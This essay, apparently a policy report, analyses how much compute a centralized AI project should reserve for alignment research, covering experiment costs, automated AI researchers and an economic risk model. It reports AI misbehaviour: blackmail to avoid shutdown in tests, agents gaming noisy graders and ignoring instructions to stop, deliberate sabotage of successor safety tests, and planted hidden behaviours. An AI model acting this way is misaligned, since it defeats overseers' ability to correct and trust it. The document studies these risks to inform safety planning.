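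Adjustable rules also have weaknesses. A company could train its models to underperform on the tests that set its share, although the AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably catch this. Risk estimates depend on judgement, so companies will lobby the assessors, and a hostile government could use the estimates to punish a company it dislikes. A ceiling on near-term risk may also do little for long-term research. A fixed compute share is easier to apply equally to everyone. It may also be nearly as efficient, since in Gan's model committing early to a constant share loses little unless safety work also advances capabilities.

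The founders of a joint project could fix a minimum share in the treaty, together with a schedule that raises it when agreed measurements pass set levels. The schedule would matter because amending the treaty takes two thirds of the votes under Forethought's voting rules. A single fixed number would therefore be hard to lower when the project was under time pressure, but it would be just as hard to raise in response to new evidence of danger.

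## How much compute can alignment research use well?

A minimum share of compute helps only if safety researchers can turn it into results. How much they can use depends on the kind of research, since an experiment can cost a few dollars or hundreds of millions.

### What each kind of research costs

Researchers often report the size of their models and the amount of training text rather than chip-hours. A standard approximation links the two:

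training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words and word fragments it learns from. One H800 chip-hour provides about 8.9 × 10¹⁷ operations, based on Denain and Wu's figures for the chip and 25 percent utilisation.

Theoretical alignment research needs almost no chips. Theorists can work out how an ideal agent would behave or study where today's training and oversight methods would lead in the limit, as *The Sweet Lesson* describes. The essay also argues that safety methods should scale with compute, so theorists may eventually develop methods that need many chips.

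Tests of how models behave can also take little compute. For *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), the research group Geodesic wrote 4,174 questions in which an AI system must choose between safe and unsafe conduct. At 500 tokens a question, running them all on Geodesic's models in eight wordings would take a few chip-hours at most. The group acknowledges that more realistic tests would involve long tasks and software tools, which its models could not handle. Such tests need access to stronger models and more compute.

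Geodesic also trained deliberately flawed models. It added invented texts about misbehaving AI systems to one model's training data and texts about well-behaved systems to another's, then compared the results. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on roughly 500 billion tokens, which works out to about 23,000 chip-hours, or $35,000 to $70,000.

Small experiments can also test oversight methods. In *SAFER* (2025), researchers looked inside reward models, which grade another model's answers during training. They trained some reward models on clean data, some on deliberately poisoned data and some on repaired data. The training took about 150 hours on a consumer graphics card, plus 270 hours for comparison models and 15 for the tools used to examine the reward models.

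Interpretability projects vary the most in how much compute they need. For *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), Google researchers trained tools that break a model's internal activity into simpler patterns, covering every layer of five models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Tools that follow a pattern across layers need much more compute, because the number of operations grows with the square of the number of layers unless engineers write special software. The team built the most complete version only for the two smallest models. This work may have no natural upper limit. *Why would AI companies use human level AI to do alignment* quotes an Anthropic paper's estimate that finding every such pattern in an earlier Claude model would take much more compute than training the model did.

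Developers can compare alignment methods by adding a short stage of training to an existing model. In tests using fictional scenarios, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid a shutdown. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues looked for training data that would prevent this, using sets of 3 million to 85 million tokens (*Teaching Claude Why*, 2026). Anthropic has not published the models' sizes, but if one had 100 billion parameters, one pass through the largest set would take about 57 chip-hours and one through the smallest about 2. Generating the data, testing the results and running reinforcement learning would add to this. The safety training experiments in *ThinkSafe* (2026) all ran on two H100 chips.

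Retraining a frontier model from scratch is far more expensive. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) includes data on Anthropic's training runs. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) quotes the company as saying that most of its frontier models used no more than 10²⁶ operations. A reply there notes that the statement covers most of the Claude models released in 2026, so the largest may have used more. At 25 percent utilisation, 10²⁶ operations take about 112 million chip-hours and cost $170 to $340 million. Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently, so the true cost could be higher.

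However, full retraining may not be necessary. When Geodesic spread its texts about well-behaved AI throughout training, the finished model chose the unsafe option 13.2 percent of the time. When it added them in a final stage of a billion tokens, the rate was 15.2 percent. The final stage takes about 50 chip-hours, compared with 23,000 for the full run. Geodesic could not afford to repeat its runs, so the two-point difference may be due to chance. Nobody knows whether the result holds for models hundreds of times larger.

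### What a share gives each researcher

Suppose a centralized project has 400,000 chips running all year and 200 safety researchers. The number of researchers is plausible, since Anthropic alone has hundreds of people working on safeguards, though not all of them do research. The table compares reserving 5 percent of all compute for safety with reserving 30 percent.

| | 5 percent | 30 percent |
|---|---|---|
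| Chips for safety research | 20,000 | 120,000 |
| Chips per researcher | 100 | 600 |
| Chip-hours per researcher per year | 876,000 | 5.3 million |
| Cost per researcher per year | $1.3–2.6 million | $7.9–15.8 million |
| Geodesic-sized models each researcher could train per year | 38 | 226 |
| Frontier retrainings all 200 could run per year | 1.6 | 9.4 |
| Time for one frontier retraining on all the safety chips | 234 days | 39 days |

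Even the smaller share, 5 percent, is generous by outside standards. It would give each researcher in the project at least $25,000 of compute every week. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four chips at a time. Riggs, in *Brandon Riggs's Quick takes*, doubts that safety experiments costing $5,000 to $50,000 in compute are always worth the money.

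With a 30 percent share, each researcher could train more than four Geodesic-sized models a week. Nobody could plan that many experiments carefully and make sense of the results. But the larger share would make some joint experiments possible. Comparing two alignment methods on frontier models, with two runs of each method to allow for chance, would take about 450 million chip-hours. That would use the whole 5 percent share for more than two and a half years, or the whole 30 percent share for five months.

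Some useful experiments fall between these extremes. Geodesic could not test whether its results hold for larger models. Training a model with ten times as many parameters on ten times as much text would take a hundred times as much compute, or about 2.3 million chip-hours. Training four versions four times each would take 37 million chip-hours, a fifth of what the 5 percent share provides in a year.

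The main reason to reserve a large share of compute is to run a few big experiments. The founders could give each researcher a modest allowance and keep the rest for projects that need thousands of chips at once. If they divided a 30 percent share equally among 200 people, much of it would probably go to waste.

### What stops researchers from using more

Good ideas can save a lot of compute. Kutasov's team first trained Claude on 30 million tokens of examples in which an assistant resists temptation in situations like those in the tests. Misconduct fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also explained why the assistant acted well, it fell to about 3 percent, and nearly three times as much of this data brought it down to about 1 percent. The team then matched its best result with only 3 million tokens of a different kind of data, in which an assistant advises a user who faces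 an ethical dilemma. A team with more chips but no new ideas could have kept enlarging the first data set for little benefit.

Experiments also need people who can tell whether an improvement is real. Training on situations close to the tests lowered the measured misconduct, but the models did no better in broader audits. Anyone who looked only at the test score would have thought the problem was solved. Human attention is scarce. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese technology press report, states that one of Anthropic's monitoring systems flags about 100,000 transcripts of AI activity for further checks each week, and staff review about 50 of them. AI systems may take over more of the work, although *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* argues that institutional barriers would still hold alignment research back.

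Alignment researchers need access to the right models and code to make much use of chips. Kutasov's team worked with the unfinished version of Claude Sonnet 4 and with Anthropic's own reinforcement learning tasks, which an outside laboratory could not get. They also needed older models, and used Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 because Anthropic had trained both on text gathered before it published the blackmail tests, so that text could not have described the tests. To use a large share of its compute for safety, a centralized project would have to give its safety staff the newest models and training code, and keep old versions in working order.

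Some work also has to happen in sequence. If each frontier retraining depends on the results of the last, five rounds take more than six months even with a 30 percent share of compute, not counting the time researchers need to study the results between runs. More chips shorten the runs but not that study time.

Large experiments also need engineers. To study several layers at once, McDougall and colleagues had to split their tools across many chips, limit the traffic between the chips and write software that skips unnecessary calculations. Without engineers who can do this, a safety division might have enough chips for an experiment and still be unable to run it. Capability teams employ many such engineers, so the project could lend some to safety research, but capability managers would have to give up part of their teams' work.

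### Is safety research short of compute?

Many safety researchers report a shortage of compute. OpenAI's Superalignment team asked for chips and reportedly did not get them. Geodesic relied on donated time on a British supercomputer and trained many small models instead of a few capable ones. The *SAFER* researchers used small models because they lacked compute. In the 2024 survey of academics, 85 percent had no budget for cloud computing. *Why would AI companies use human level AI to do alignment* argues that safety researchers would probably run many more expensive experiments if compute were cheap.

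These complaints support different remedies. University researchers with four chips would gain nothing from a larger safety share inside a project that didn't let outsiders use its chips. They would need time on those chips or on public clusters. The Superalignment case is better evidence for guaranteeing safety a minimum share of compute inside the project, because the team's own managers controlled the chips, but it involves one company and happened more than two years ago.

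Anthropic's recent experience is harder to interpret. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, quotes an Anthropic researcher as being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute" rather than on writing code. It also reports that METR, which reviewed research at the company over 11 weeks, foresaw no significant shortage of compute for experiments in the coming year. Tadepalli reconciles the two by assuming that Anthropic will buy or reassign more chips. None of this evidence separates safety research from capability research, and a company's safety teams can lack chips even when the company has plenty for experiments.

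The opposite case starts from the small size of most published safety experiments. If a useful experiment needs only 50 or 500 chip-hours, a division with 175 million a year will struggle to use them all. But researchers design experiments for the chips they have, so a shortage would also produce small experiments. Anthropic's researchers, who have more chips, still train on small data sets in much of their alignment work. In a study of a related method, Anthropic used 41 million tokens plus between 1,250 and 80,000 further examples, and repeated the training four times. Ample compute seems to have given them larger models and more reliable results without making every experiment huge.

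If a safety division had more chips than it could use, managers would be tempted to put the spare ones toward capability work. The two kinds of research often use the same methods. For instance, testing which texts make a model behave well requires the same software as testing which texts make it better at mathematics. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, therefore look for a definition that would still work if companies reframed their projects. They would rather count some harmless research as capability work than miss disguised capability work.

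*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute went into 36 improvements in training methods used by two leading models, and concludes that limits on compute alone would probably not slow such innovation dramatically. If so, capability researchers could make good use of chips that safety researchers left idle, even if those chips were a small share of the project's total.

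The evidence supports a share somewhat above the 6 percent of research compute that Anthropic reported, at least for a project with good engineers and full access to its own models. Repeating runs and testing at several model sizes would clearly improve the work, and researchers already know how to do both. There is much less evidence that 200 people could use 30 percent of all compute well from the first day. Greenblatt's formula for software progress implies that six times as many chips with the same staff would give a little over twice the output.

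### Data that could settle the argument

Dean and Larsen propose that companies log the chip-hours, user, type of work, model and data for each job. A project could use such a log to work out how much compute each safety team used and whether a few large experiments accounted for most of it. The project would also need to record how long jobs waited, how many chips sat idle and how often jobs failed.

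Long waits for compute would suggest a shortage only if few chips sat idle. If many were idle, the cause would more likely be poor scheduling or too few engineers.

Job logs leave out experiments that never ran, so a project should also keep a record of every request for compute, the decision, and the reason for it. If managers often turned down proposals that independent reviewers rated highly, the safety share would be too small. This record could still mislead, because researchers stop asking when they expect a refusal and ask for more than they need when they expect a cut.

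A trial would be more reliable than records alone. The project could choose half its safety teams at random, double their compute allocation for three months, and leave the other teams' allocation unchanged. Reviewers who did not know which teams had the extra compute could then compare the results. Three months is too short for the largest experiments, but long enough to find out whether teams can use more compute for ordinary ones.

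### How fast staff can grow

The number of trained researchers partly determines how fast safety's share of staff can grow. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay from 2023, cites an estimate of 300 full-time technical safety researchers worldwide. Stephen McAleese counted about 600 in 2025. If the two counts are comparable, the field roughly doubled between them.

According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the record capacity of a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, a rate of nearly elevenfold in two years. If the project's compute grew at that rate and its safety staff grew by 30 percent a year, a constant 5 percent share of compute would give each safety researcher about six times as much after two years. Raising the share to 30 percent immediately would give the same increase. Some of the extra compute would go to studying larger models, so the number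 of experiments would grow less.

Suppose the project has 1,000 research staff, of whom 200 work on safety. To raise safety's share from 20 to 30 percent by hiring alone, it would need 143 more safety researchers, almost a quarter of the number McAleese counted worldwide. If the safety staff grew by 30 percent a year, this would take about two years. A project that merged several laboratories would start with all their safety teams, but it could only do that once.

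Managers could expand the safety teams faster by moving 100 people from capability research. Many would already know the models and the training code, which new recruits would have to learn. But they would need time to learn what makes a safety experiment informative, and some might continue their old work under a new title. The founders could set a minimum for safety staff as well as compute, and raise the compute minimum in steps as the safety teams grew.

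## What changes when AI systems do the safety research?

A shortage of researchers limits how much compute a safety team can use. Automated safety research loosens this limit because AI systems do most of the work, while humans set the tasks and check the results. The team can use the same chips to run both the experiments and the AI systems that conduct them.

By Greenblatt's formula, with six times as many chips and the same staff, research output is a little over twice as high. If the chips also run AI systems that increase labour sixfold, output rises sixfold. This assumes that AI systems can replace people at every step, including choosing what to study and judging the results, and so far they cannot.

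### From chip-hours to working hours

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, ran AI researchers based on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 for about $4 an hour each, and paid human researchers $150 an hour. At $2 per chip-hour, $4 buys two chip-hours. The real requirement is probably lower, because the $4 is based on the prices Anthropic charges customers. A compute share converts into labour as follows:

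AI working hours = safety chip-hours × fraction that runs AI researchers ÷ chip-hours per working hour

In the earlier example of a project with 400,000 chips, a 5 percent share gives safety about 175 million chip-hours a year. If half of those run AI researchers, the safety division gets about 44 million working hours, compared with 400,000 from a human staff of 200. The table shows other ways to divide the same chips.

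| Safety chips that run AI researchers | AI researchers working around the clock | AI working hours per year | Chip-hours for experiments per AI working hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 4.4 million | 38 |
| 20% | 2,000 | 17.5 million | 8 |
| 50% | 5,000 | 43.8 million | 2 |
| 80% | 8,000 | 70.1 million | 0.5 |

The best split between running AI researchers and running their experiments depends on the experiments. Chen and colleagues' AI researchers worked in teams of five for up to 48 hours and produced roughly 150 scored methods per problem, each of which took about half an hour of training on one chip. A full-length run cost up to $960 for the researchers and only $110 to $225 for the training. Training would instead be the larger expense if an experiment required retraining a frontier model. A single retraining would take about 112 million chip-hours, or 64 percent of the division's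 chips for the year.

Automation also weakens rules about staff, because once AI systems do most of the research, a team's share of compute largely determines its share of labour. In Gan's starting split, capability research gets 50 percent of compute and safety research gets 5 percent. If each spends half its chips on AI researchers, the project has 50,000 AI researchers on capabilities and 5,000 on safety. The project could still meet a rule that reserves 20 percent of its 1,000 human research jobs for safety, but safety would have only 9 percent of the combined human and AI workforce.

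### How much research AI systems already lead

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude led about 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. According to IT之家, the company drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other internal documents, and sorted them into 378 types. Claude investigated how staff did each type of task and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude model then rated each type on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90 percent of the work, but did none of it on its own.

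Anthropic used its own model, Claude, to rate Claude, so outside evaluators would need to repeat the rating before a treaty could rely on it. The tasks also came from model development in general, so the 26 percent figure doesn't show how much safety research Claude leads.

EconoTimes reported that in one July week, AI-driven research used about 12 percent of Anthropic's research compute and safety used 6 percent. The two categories can overlap, since compute that runs an AI doing safety research fits both. The 12 percent share may be so far below 26 percent because Claude leads many small tasks while people still direct the largest training runs.

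Some outside evidence suggests that automation is speeding up research. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. That estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80 percent of the current speed-up.

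Forecasts put full automation fairly close. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an extrapolation in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027. A preprint by Lermen (2026) cites OpenAI's chief scientist, who predicts a fully automated research system by 2028, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, who gives a 60 percent chance of AI research without human involvement by the end of 2028. Both men work for companies that gain from such expectations, but a joint project that takes two years to negotiate should plan for the possibility that they are right.

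### Experiments in automated alignment research

In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude agents worked on an open alignment problem, whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of zero meant that the strong model did only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100 percent meant that it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23 percent in a week. The agents reached 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result also did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026).

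In August, Chen and colleagues tested agents on a wider range of problems, asking them to fix ten known failures in small open models, such as deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful). Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it and saw its score on three to five tests. The total score was a geometric mean, so a method got zero if even one test showed no improvement. The researchers kept a further test hidden from the agents and rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. A monitoring model read the code before each run, and the agents had to describe their methods in writing before they saw any results.

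For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on the hidden test. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But when agents optimised for just one test, the improvement did not carry over to others. The results therefore depended heavily on the number and variety of tests, which people had chosen.

The agents also beat proposals from 28 human safety researchers, taking about six hours on average to do so. That comparison favours the agents, because the humans had up to eight hours to write down an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing a score. On deception, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and the average human idea closed 20 percent, but the best agent method beat the best human idea by only 20 percent. Picking the best of many scores also exaggerates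 the result. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by normally distributed noise, the top score would on average be about 2.6 standard deviations too high.

In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of the slightly stronger Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions and reached an alignment score of 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. Its best data set had only about 2,400 examples. This result is probably the most useful one for a centralized project, because each generation of models would have to help align the next. But the score covers only the ten failures Sonnet was working on, and nobody tested whether the gains would last through further reinforcement learning.

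Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of it consisted of resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score. The alignment team at the research organisation Arcadia Impact reports a more serious case of the same behaviour in *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*. The team gave groups of four to six Claude agents three tasks, and each run lasted about 16 hours. In the task of gathering evidence for an essay, another model graded the drafts. The agents soon worked out that the grades were noisy and kept resubmitting the same text. After about 150 submissions the essay had barely changed, and the agents went back to chasing the score even after the researchers told them to stop.

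Arcadia's most successful run came about by accident. The agents had to give a model a hidden behaviour that would survive later training, and they reached the maximum score almost at once. Since they could not raise their score any further, they invented harder tests and found a better method. The researchers also overrated some runs and underrated others. One thought a run had gone well until several small cheats turned up in the logs, and a researcher who had dismissed an essay run later learned that it contained some real research.

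### The case for saving compute

If AI systems will soon do most safety research, a project could save compute until they are good at it. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that because humans are slow and scarce, developers will need AI systems that match the best human alignment researchers. Ensuring that AI systems far more capable than people are safe may take a huge amount of difficult work, and rapid progress would leave little time to do it. In a talk on automating alignment, Carlsmith adds that without help from AI systems, developers might have to limit capabilities very sharply.

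The same chips should also run better AI researchers later. Anthropic says AI systems could reliably complete software tasks about four minutes long in March 2024 and 12 hours long two years later. If AI labour is improving that quickly, an hour of it in 2028 could accomplish as much as many hours today.

A project can't save unused chip-hours for later, so the founders would have to reserve a claim on future compute. For instance, they could commit to raising safety's share of compute once AI systems lead half of the project's research. IFP, an American policy institute, proposed a similar approach in August 2026. When automated AI research crosses a threshold for severe risk, the government would encourage companies to move compute and talent from the riskiest work to safety research or useful applications. An independent party would need to measure whether such a threshold had been reached,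 because managers who wanted to keep their chips could go on classifying their AI systems as assistants after the systems had started leading research.

Waiting also delays the preparatory work. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) separates running experiments from conceptual work, which includes deciding what alignment means and how to measure it. Running alignment experiments takes mostly the same skills as running capability experiments, so AI systems will acquire those skills anyway. Conceptual work is harder to automate because nobody has a reliable test for progress in it. Cotton-Barratt therefore wants people to work on better measurements, which will make AI-run experiments more valuable when they arrive. A project that saved all its safety compute for 2028 might then have millions of AI working hours but no good tests to use them on.

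In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) calls the companies' plans for speeding up safety research with AI "nebulous" and argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. If Lifland is right, saving compute for a short burst of automated safety research would be a poor substitute for slowing capability research.

### Why the results are hard to trust

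Capability researchers can usually train a model, test it and see whether it improved, but alignment researchers can't safely give a powerful system the chance to cause a disaster and watch what it does. They rely on indirect signs, such as honesty tests and measurements of a model's internal activity, and have to judge what those imply. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that AI systems could do this work in good faith and still convince everyone that a dangerous system is safe.

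One argument is that passing several safety tests is weaker evidence when the tests share blind spots. Suppose five tests each have a 20 percent chance of passing a misaligned model. The model would pass all five about one time in 3,000 if the tests fail independently, but one time in five if they all share the same blind spot. AI researchers that are copies of the same model are likely to share blind spots, and a centralized project might have only one family of models to draw on, while competing companies at least train their models separately.

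Training could make the errors harder to find. People reward AI systems for research that looks right to them, so the mistakes that remain tend to be the ones reviewers miss. In most sciences, later experiments correct such mistakes, but in safety research the correction might come only after the project has deployed a dangerous system. Bowkis and colleagues see two possible remedies. Developers could train AI systems on research problems that people can check and hope the skill carries over to problems they can't, though they couldn't directly verify that it had. They could also split difficult judgements into smaller ones, but someone would still have to combine the smaller judgements, which would be correlated.

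Harder alignment problems also give slower feedback. If each training run takes half an hour, an agent can try dozens of ideas in two days. It can test only one in that time if the failure it is studying appears only after a model has worked alone for two days. Chen and colleagues therefore expect that alignment could improve more slowly than capabilities even when AI systems work on both. In that case, giving safety an equal share of AI labour would not be enough for it to keep pace.

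### Human review as the limit

Anthropic has already run into a shortage of human reviewers for the code that Claude writes. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) describes this as an example of Amdahl's law, which gives the most that speeding up one part of a process can achieve:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (h + (1 − h) ÷ s)

Here h is the fraction of the original time that people still need for their part, and s is how much faster AI does the rest. If human checking took 10 percent of the original time and AI did everything else 50 times faster, the whole process would go about 8.5 times faster. Even with infinitely fast AI, it would go only 10 times faster.

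In Arcadia's runs, about five agents produced a couple of hundred submissions in 16 hours, or roughly 2.5 per agent per hour. At that rate, the 44 million AI working hours in the earlier example would yield about 110 million submissions a year. A staff of 200 reviewing full-time would have 13 seconds for each. If they read only one in a thousand, they would have more than three and a half hours per submission, but would depend on AI systems to choose which ones to read. The submissions would also be difficult to review, because Arcadia's agents described their work in increasingly incomprehensible language as a run went on.

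AI reviewers can help with some of this. Anthropic estimates that its automated code reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website. A reader of Arcadia's account suggested having one agent write instructions for a method and another build it from those instructions alone. A method would then score well only if its instructions were clear enough to follow, and clear instructions would also help human reviewers.

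### Sabotage

A misaligned AI system might do safety research badly on purpose, for example by hiding a flaw in a test that its successor has to pass. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90 of its code* (2026), Anthropic warns that when AI systems build their successors, occasional alignment flaws could multiply with each generation while people understand them less and less, and developers could lose control. Reserving more compute for safety would make this worse, because the same unreliable system would do more work.

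Chen and colleagues' monitor caught agents that often wrote down their intention to cheat. The researchers accept that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent could tamper with the scoring or select favourable runs. They suggest using AI researchers to develop better monitoring and to train models whose reasoning is easier to follow. Carlsmith likewise wants to use automated experiments to test oversight methods and ways to detect scheming. Results in these areas are easier to check because people can plant a known flaw and see whether a method finds it.

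The experiments so far support spending compute on AI-run research when several good tests exist and people can inspect the winning method, but they don't support letting AI systems decide whether a new model is safe. A centralized project would need to keep human staff to make that decision and design the tests, however cheap AI labour becomes.

### Access to the newest models

Two teams with the same number of chips can have very different AI workforces if one has a better model. Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same task of speeding up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A safety team limited to the older model would probably not have closed that gap by running more copies.

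Old models are also poorly suited to aligning new ones. Sonnet 5, which scores 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, came close to matching Anthropic's own alignment training on a model that scores 158. Nobody knows whether it could do the same for a model 20 points above it. If capability researchers get each new model first and use it to build the next, the gap will widen while safety researchers wait for access. The founding agreement could prevent this by giving safety staff access to each model by the day it finishes training.

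Anthropic is trying a rule that would give safety researchers a head start. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capability research. He also suggested that the law should require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend. Safety researchers could use the model during the wait, because the proposal bars only work that makes future frontier models more capable.

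A waiting period reserves each new model for safety research for a fixed time, instead of reserving a percentage of compute. No one has to agree on the right percentage, and the wait keeps its effect when total compute doubles. If a new model arrived every two months, a 14-day wait would reserve the best model for safety research 23 percent of the time. With a 90-day wait, capability researchers would always be one or two models behind.

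Lifland's group modelled the delay from keeping such a rule in place while AI systems take over AI research. A 14-day wait would postpone full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Waits of 60 to 90 days would postpone the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These are medians with wide uncertainty, and the estimates for the longer waits assume that the rule covers every small improvement. Amodei's proposal applies only to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a developer could avoid it by upgrading its models in small steps.

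The head start helps little unless the safety division has enough chips to use the new model heavily. In 14 days, a division with 20,000 chips has 6.7 million chip-hours. If it spends half of them on running AI researchers, at two chip-hours per working hour, it gets about 1.7 million working hours with the new model, or 840 years of full-time human work. With 1,000 chips, it would get 42 years. A joint project could raise both figures by lending the safety division some of the capability teams' chips during each wait. Without close rivals, it would also lose less by waiting than a competing company does.

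## How large should the share be, when should it be spent, and who should give it up?

Proposals for fixed shares include at most an estimate of how much their rules would slow AI. They don't estimate how much the reserved compute would improve safety. Gan's economic model covers both effects, as well as what would be lost by taking the chips from customers or from capability research.

Gan borrowed the main risk figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and chose most of the other inputs for illustration. The percentages below follow from those assumptions and are not estimates of how dangerous AI is.

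### The model step by step

The model covers one laboratory during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can do all the coding in AI research and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually every intellectual task. At what Gan calls full speed, the lab keeps its starting split of 50 percent of compute for capability research (x), 5 percent for safety research (s) and 45 percent for customers. Its total compute, K, doubles every six months.

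Capability, F, rises from 0 at the start of the period to 1 at the end:

dF/dt = φ(F) × (x × K)^ε

The term φ(F) grows tenfold over the period because better models speed up research. Gan sets ε at one half, so a lab that halves its research share works at 71 percent of its former speed. It finishes after 22.1 months instead of 18, a delay of only about four months, because the slower lab has more chips by the time it reaches the later stages.

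Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S:

dS/dt = σ × y(s)

y(s) = ψ + (1 − ψ)(s/s₀)^α

Here s₀ is the starting share of 5 percent, and σ is the knowledge that a month of work at that share adds, which Gan puts at 0.086. ψ is the part of learning that needs no reserved chips, such as what a lab learns from studying models already in use, and α sets how quickly returns diminish. Both ψ and α are one half. Doubling the share to 10 percent gives y = 0.5 + 0.5 × √2 ≈ 1.21, so safety researchers learn about 21 percent faster. Quadrupling it to 20 percent makes them learn 50 percent faster.

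The hazard is the chance per month that people permanently lose control of AI, if they have not lost it already:

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

The term h(F) covers the danger from running models at the lab's current level of capability, which adds up month after month. The term k(F) is the danger of training a stronger model, and it depends on how much capability the lab gains, not on how long that takes. Slowing down therefore increases exposure to the first danger, but it also gives researchers more time to learn before each new level of capability. Knowledge reduces both dangers. A year of safety research at the 5 percent share adds about 1.03 units of knowledge, which cuts all later hazard to 36 percent of what it would have been.

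If H is the hazard summed over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). At full speed, H is 1.39 and the probability is 75 percent. Three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months.

### Where the risk figures come from

In the AI Futures Project's example, assessors judge that a full-speed takeoff would last 18 months and carry a 75 percent chance of an AI takeover. They think rules limiting each company's risk could lower that chance to around 40 percent. Gan treats this drop as the effect of a 12-month pause during which safety research continues, then calculates how productive that research must be to achieve it.

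Gan credits the whole improvement to a year of extra learning, which probably makes safety research look too productive. The AI Futures Project expects risk limits to work partly in other ways, such as by leading companies to choose safer but less efficient designs or to withdraw a model that misbehaves.

The result depends heavily on how productive safety research is assumed to be. If it were half as productive and the underlying dangers stayed the same, the risk at full speed would be 93.5 percent, and nearly tripling the safety share would lower it only to 88.4 percent. The starting risk is just as uncertain. When Gan runs the model with a starting risk of 25 percent instead of 75, the same policy lowers risk to 16.3 percent.

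### How much a larger share buys

For the main results, Gan caps customers' losses at 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would have received during the takeoff period, or about two months' worth. Value rises with the square root of compute, so customers who lose half their chips lose only 29 percent of the value.

With that limit, customers can give up enough compute for a constant safety share of 14.8 percent. Safety researchers then learn 36 percent faster, and their extra knowledge cuts the hazard at month 18 by 43 percent. The overall risk falls from 75 to 57.7 percent. The table shows what happens when customers give up more, with capability research kept at half of all compute. The safety shares in the lower two rows follow from Gan's formula for the value of services.

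| Services customers give up, % | Safety, % of all compute | Safety, % of research compute | Risk with a constant share, % | Risk if more is spent early, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 9.1 | 75.0 | – |
| 11.5 | 14.8 | 22.8 | 57.7 | 51.0 |
| 34.5 | 30.7 | 38.0 | 40.9 | 36.0 |
| 69.1 | 45.7 | 47.8 | 31.2 | 30.0 |

Reserving more compute for safety has slowly diminishing returns. Raising safety's share from 5 to 14.8 percent lowers risk by about 1.8 percentage points for each point of compute added, and raising it from 30.7 to 45.7 percent still lowers risk by about 0.6 for each point. More safety compute helps at every level, so the right share depends on how much the people giving up the compute are willing to lose. Gan chose the 11.5 percent limit rather than deriving it.

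*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) offers one way to set such a limit. US policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. If the danger is spread over two decades, that could justify spending 5 percent of GDP every year, depending on how well the spending works. In most of the cases Jones modelled, spending at least 1 percent of GDP was worthwhile even if he gave no weight to future generations. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States in effect gave up about 4 percent of GDP to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent.

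One percent of US GDP is about $300 billion a year, some 400 times what Anthropic spends on safety compute at the $14 million a week implied by its July figure. Jones's sum covers every way of reducing AI risk, and safety researchers could not use nearly that much compute today. Still, the comparison suggests that something other than the value of the lives at stake keeps the safety share low.

### Spending it early or late

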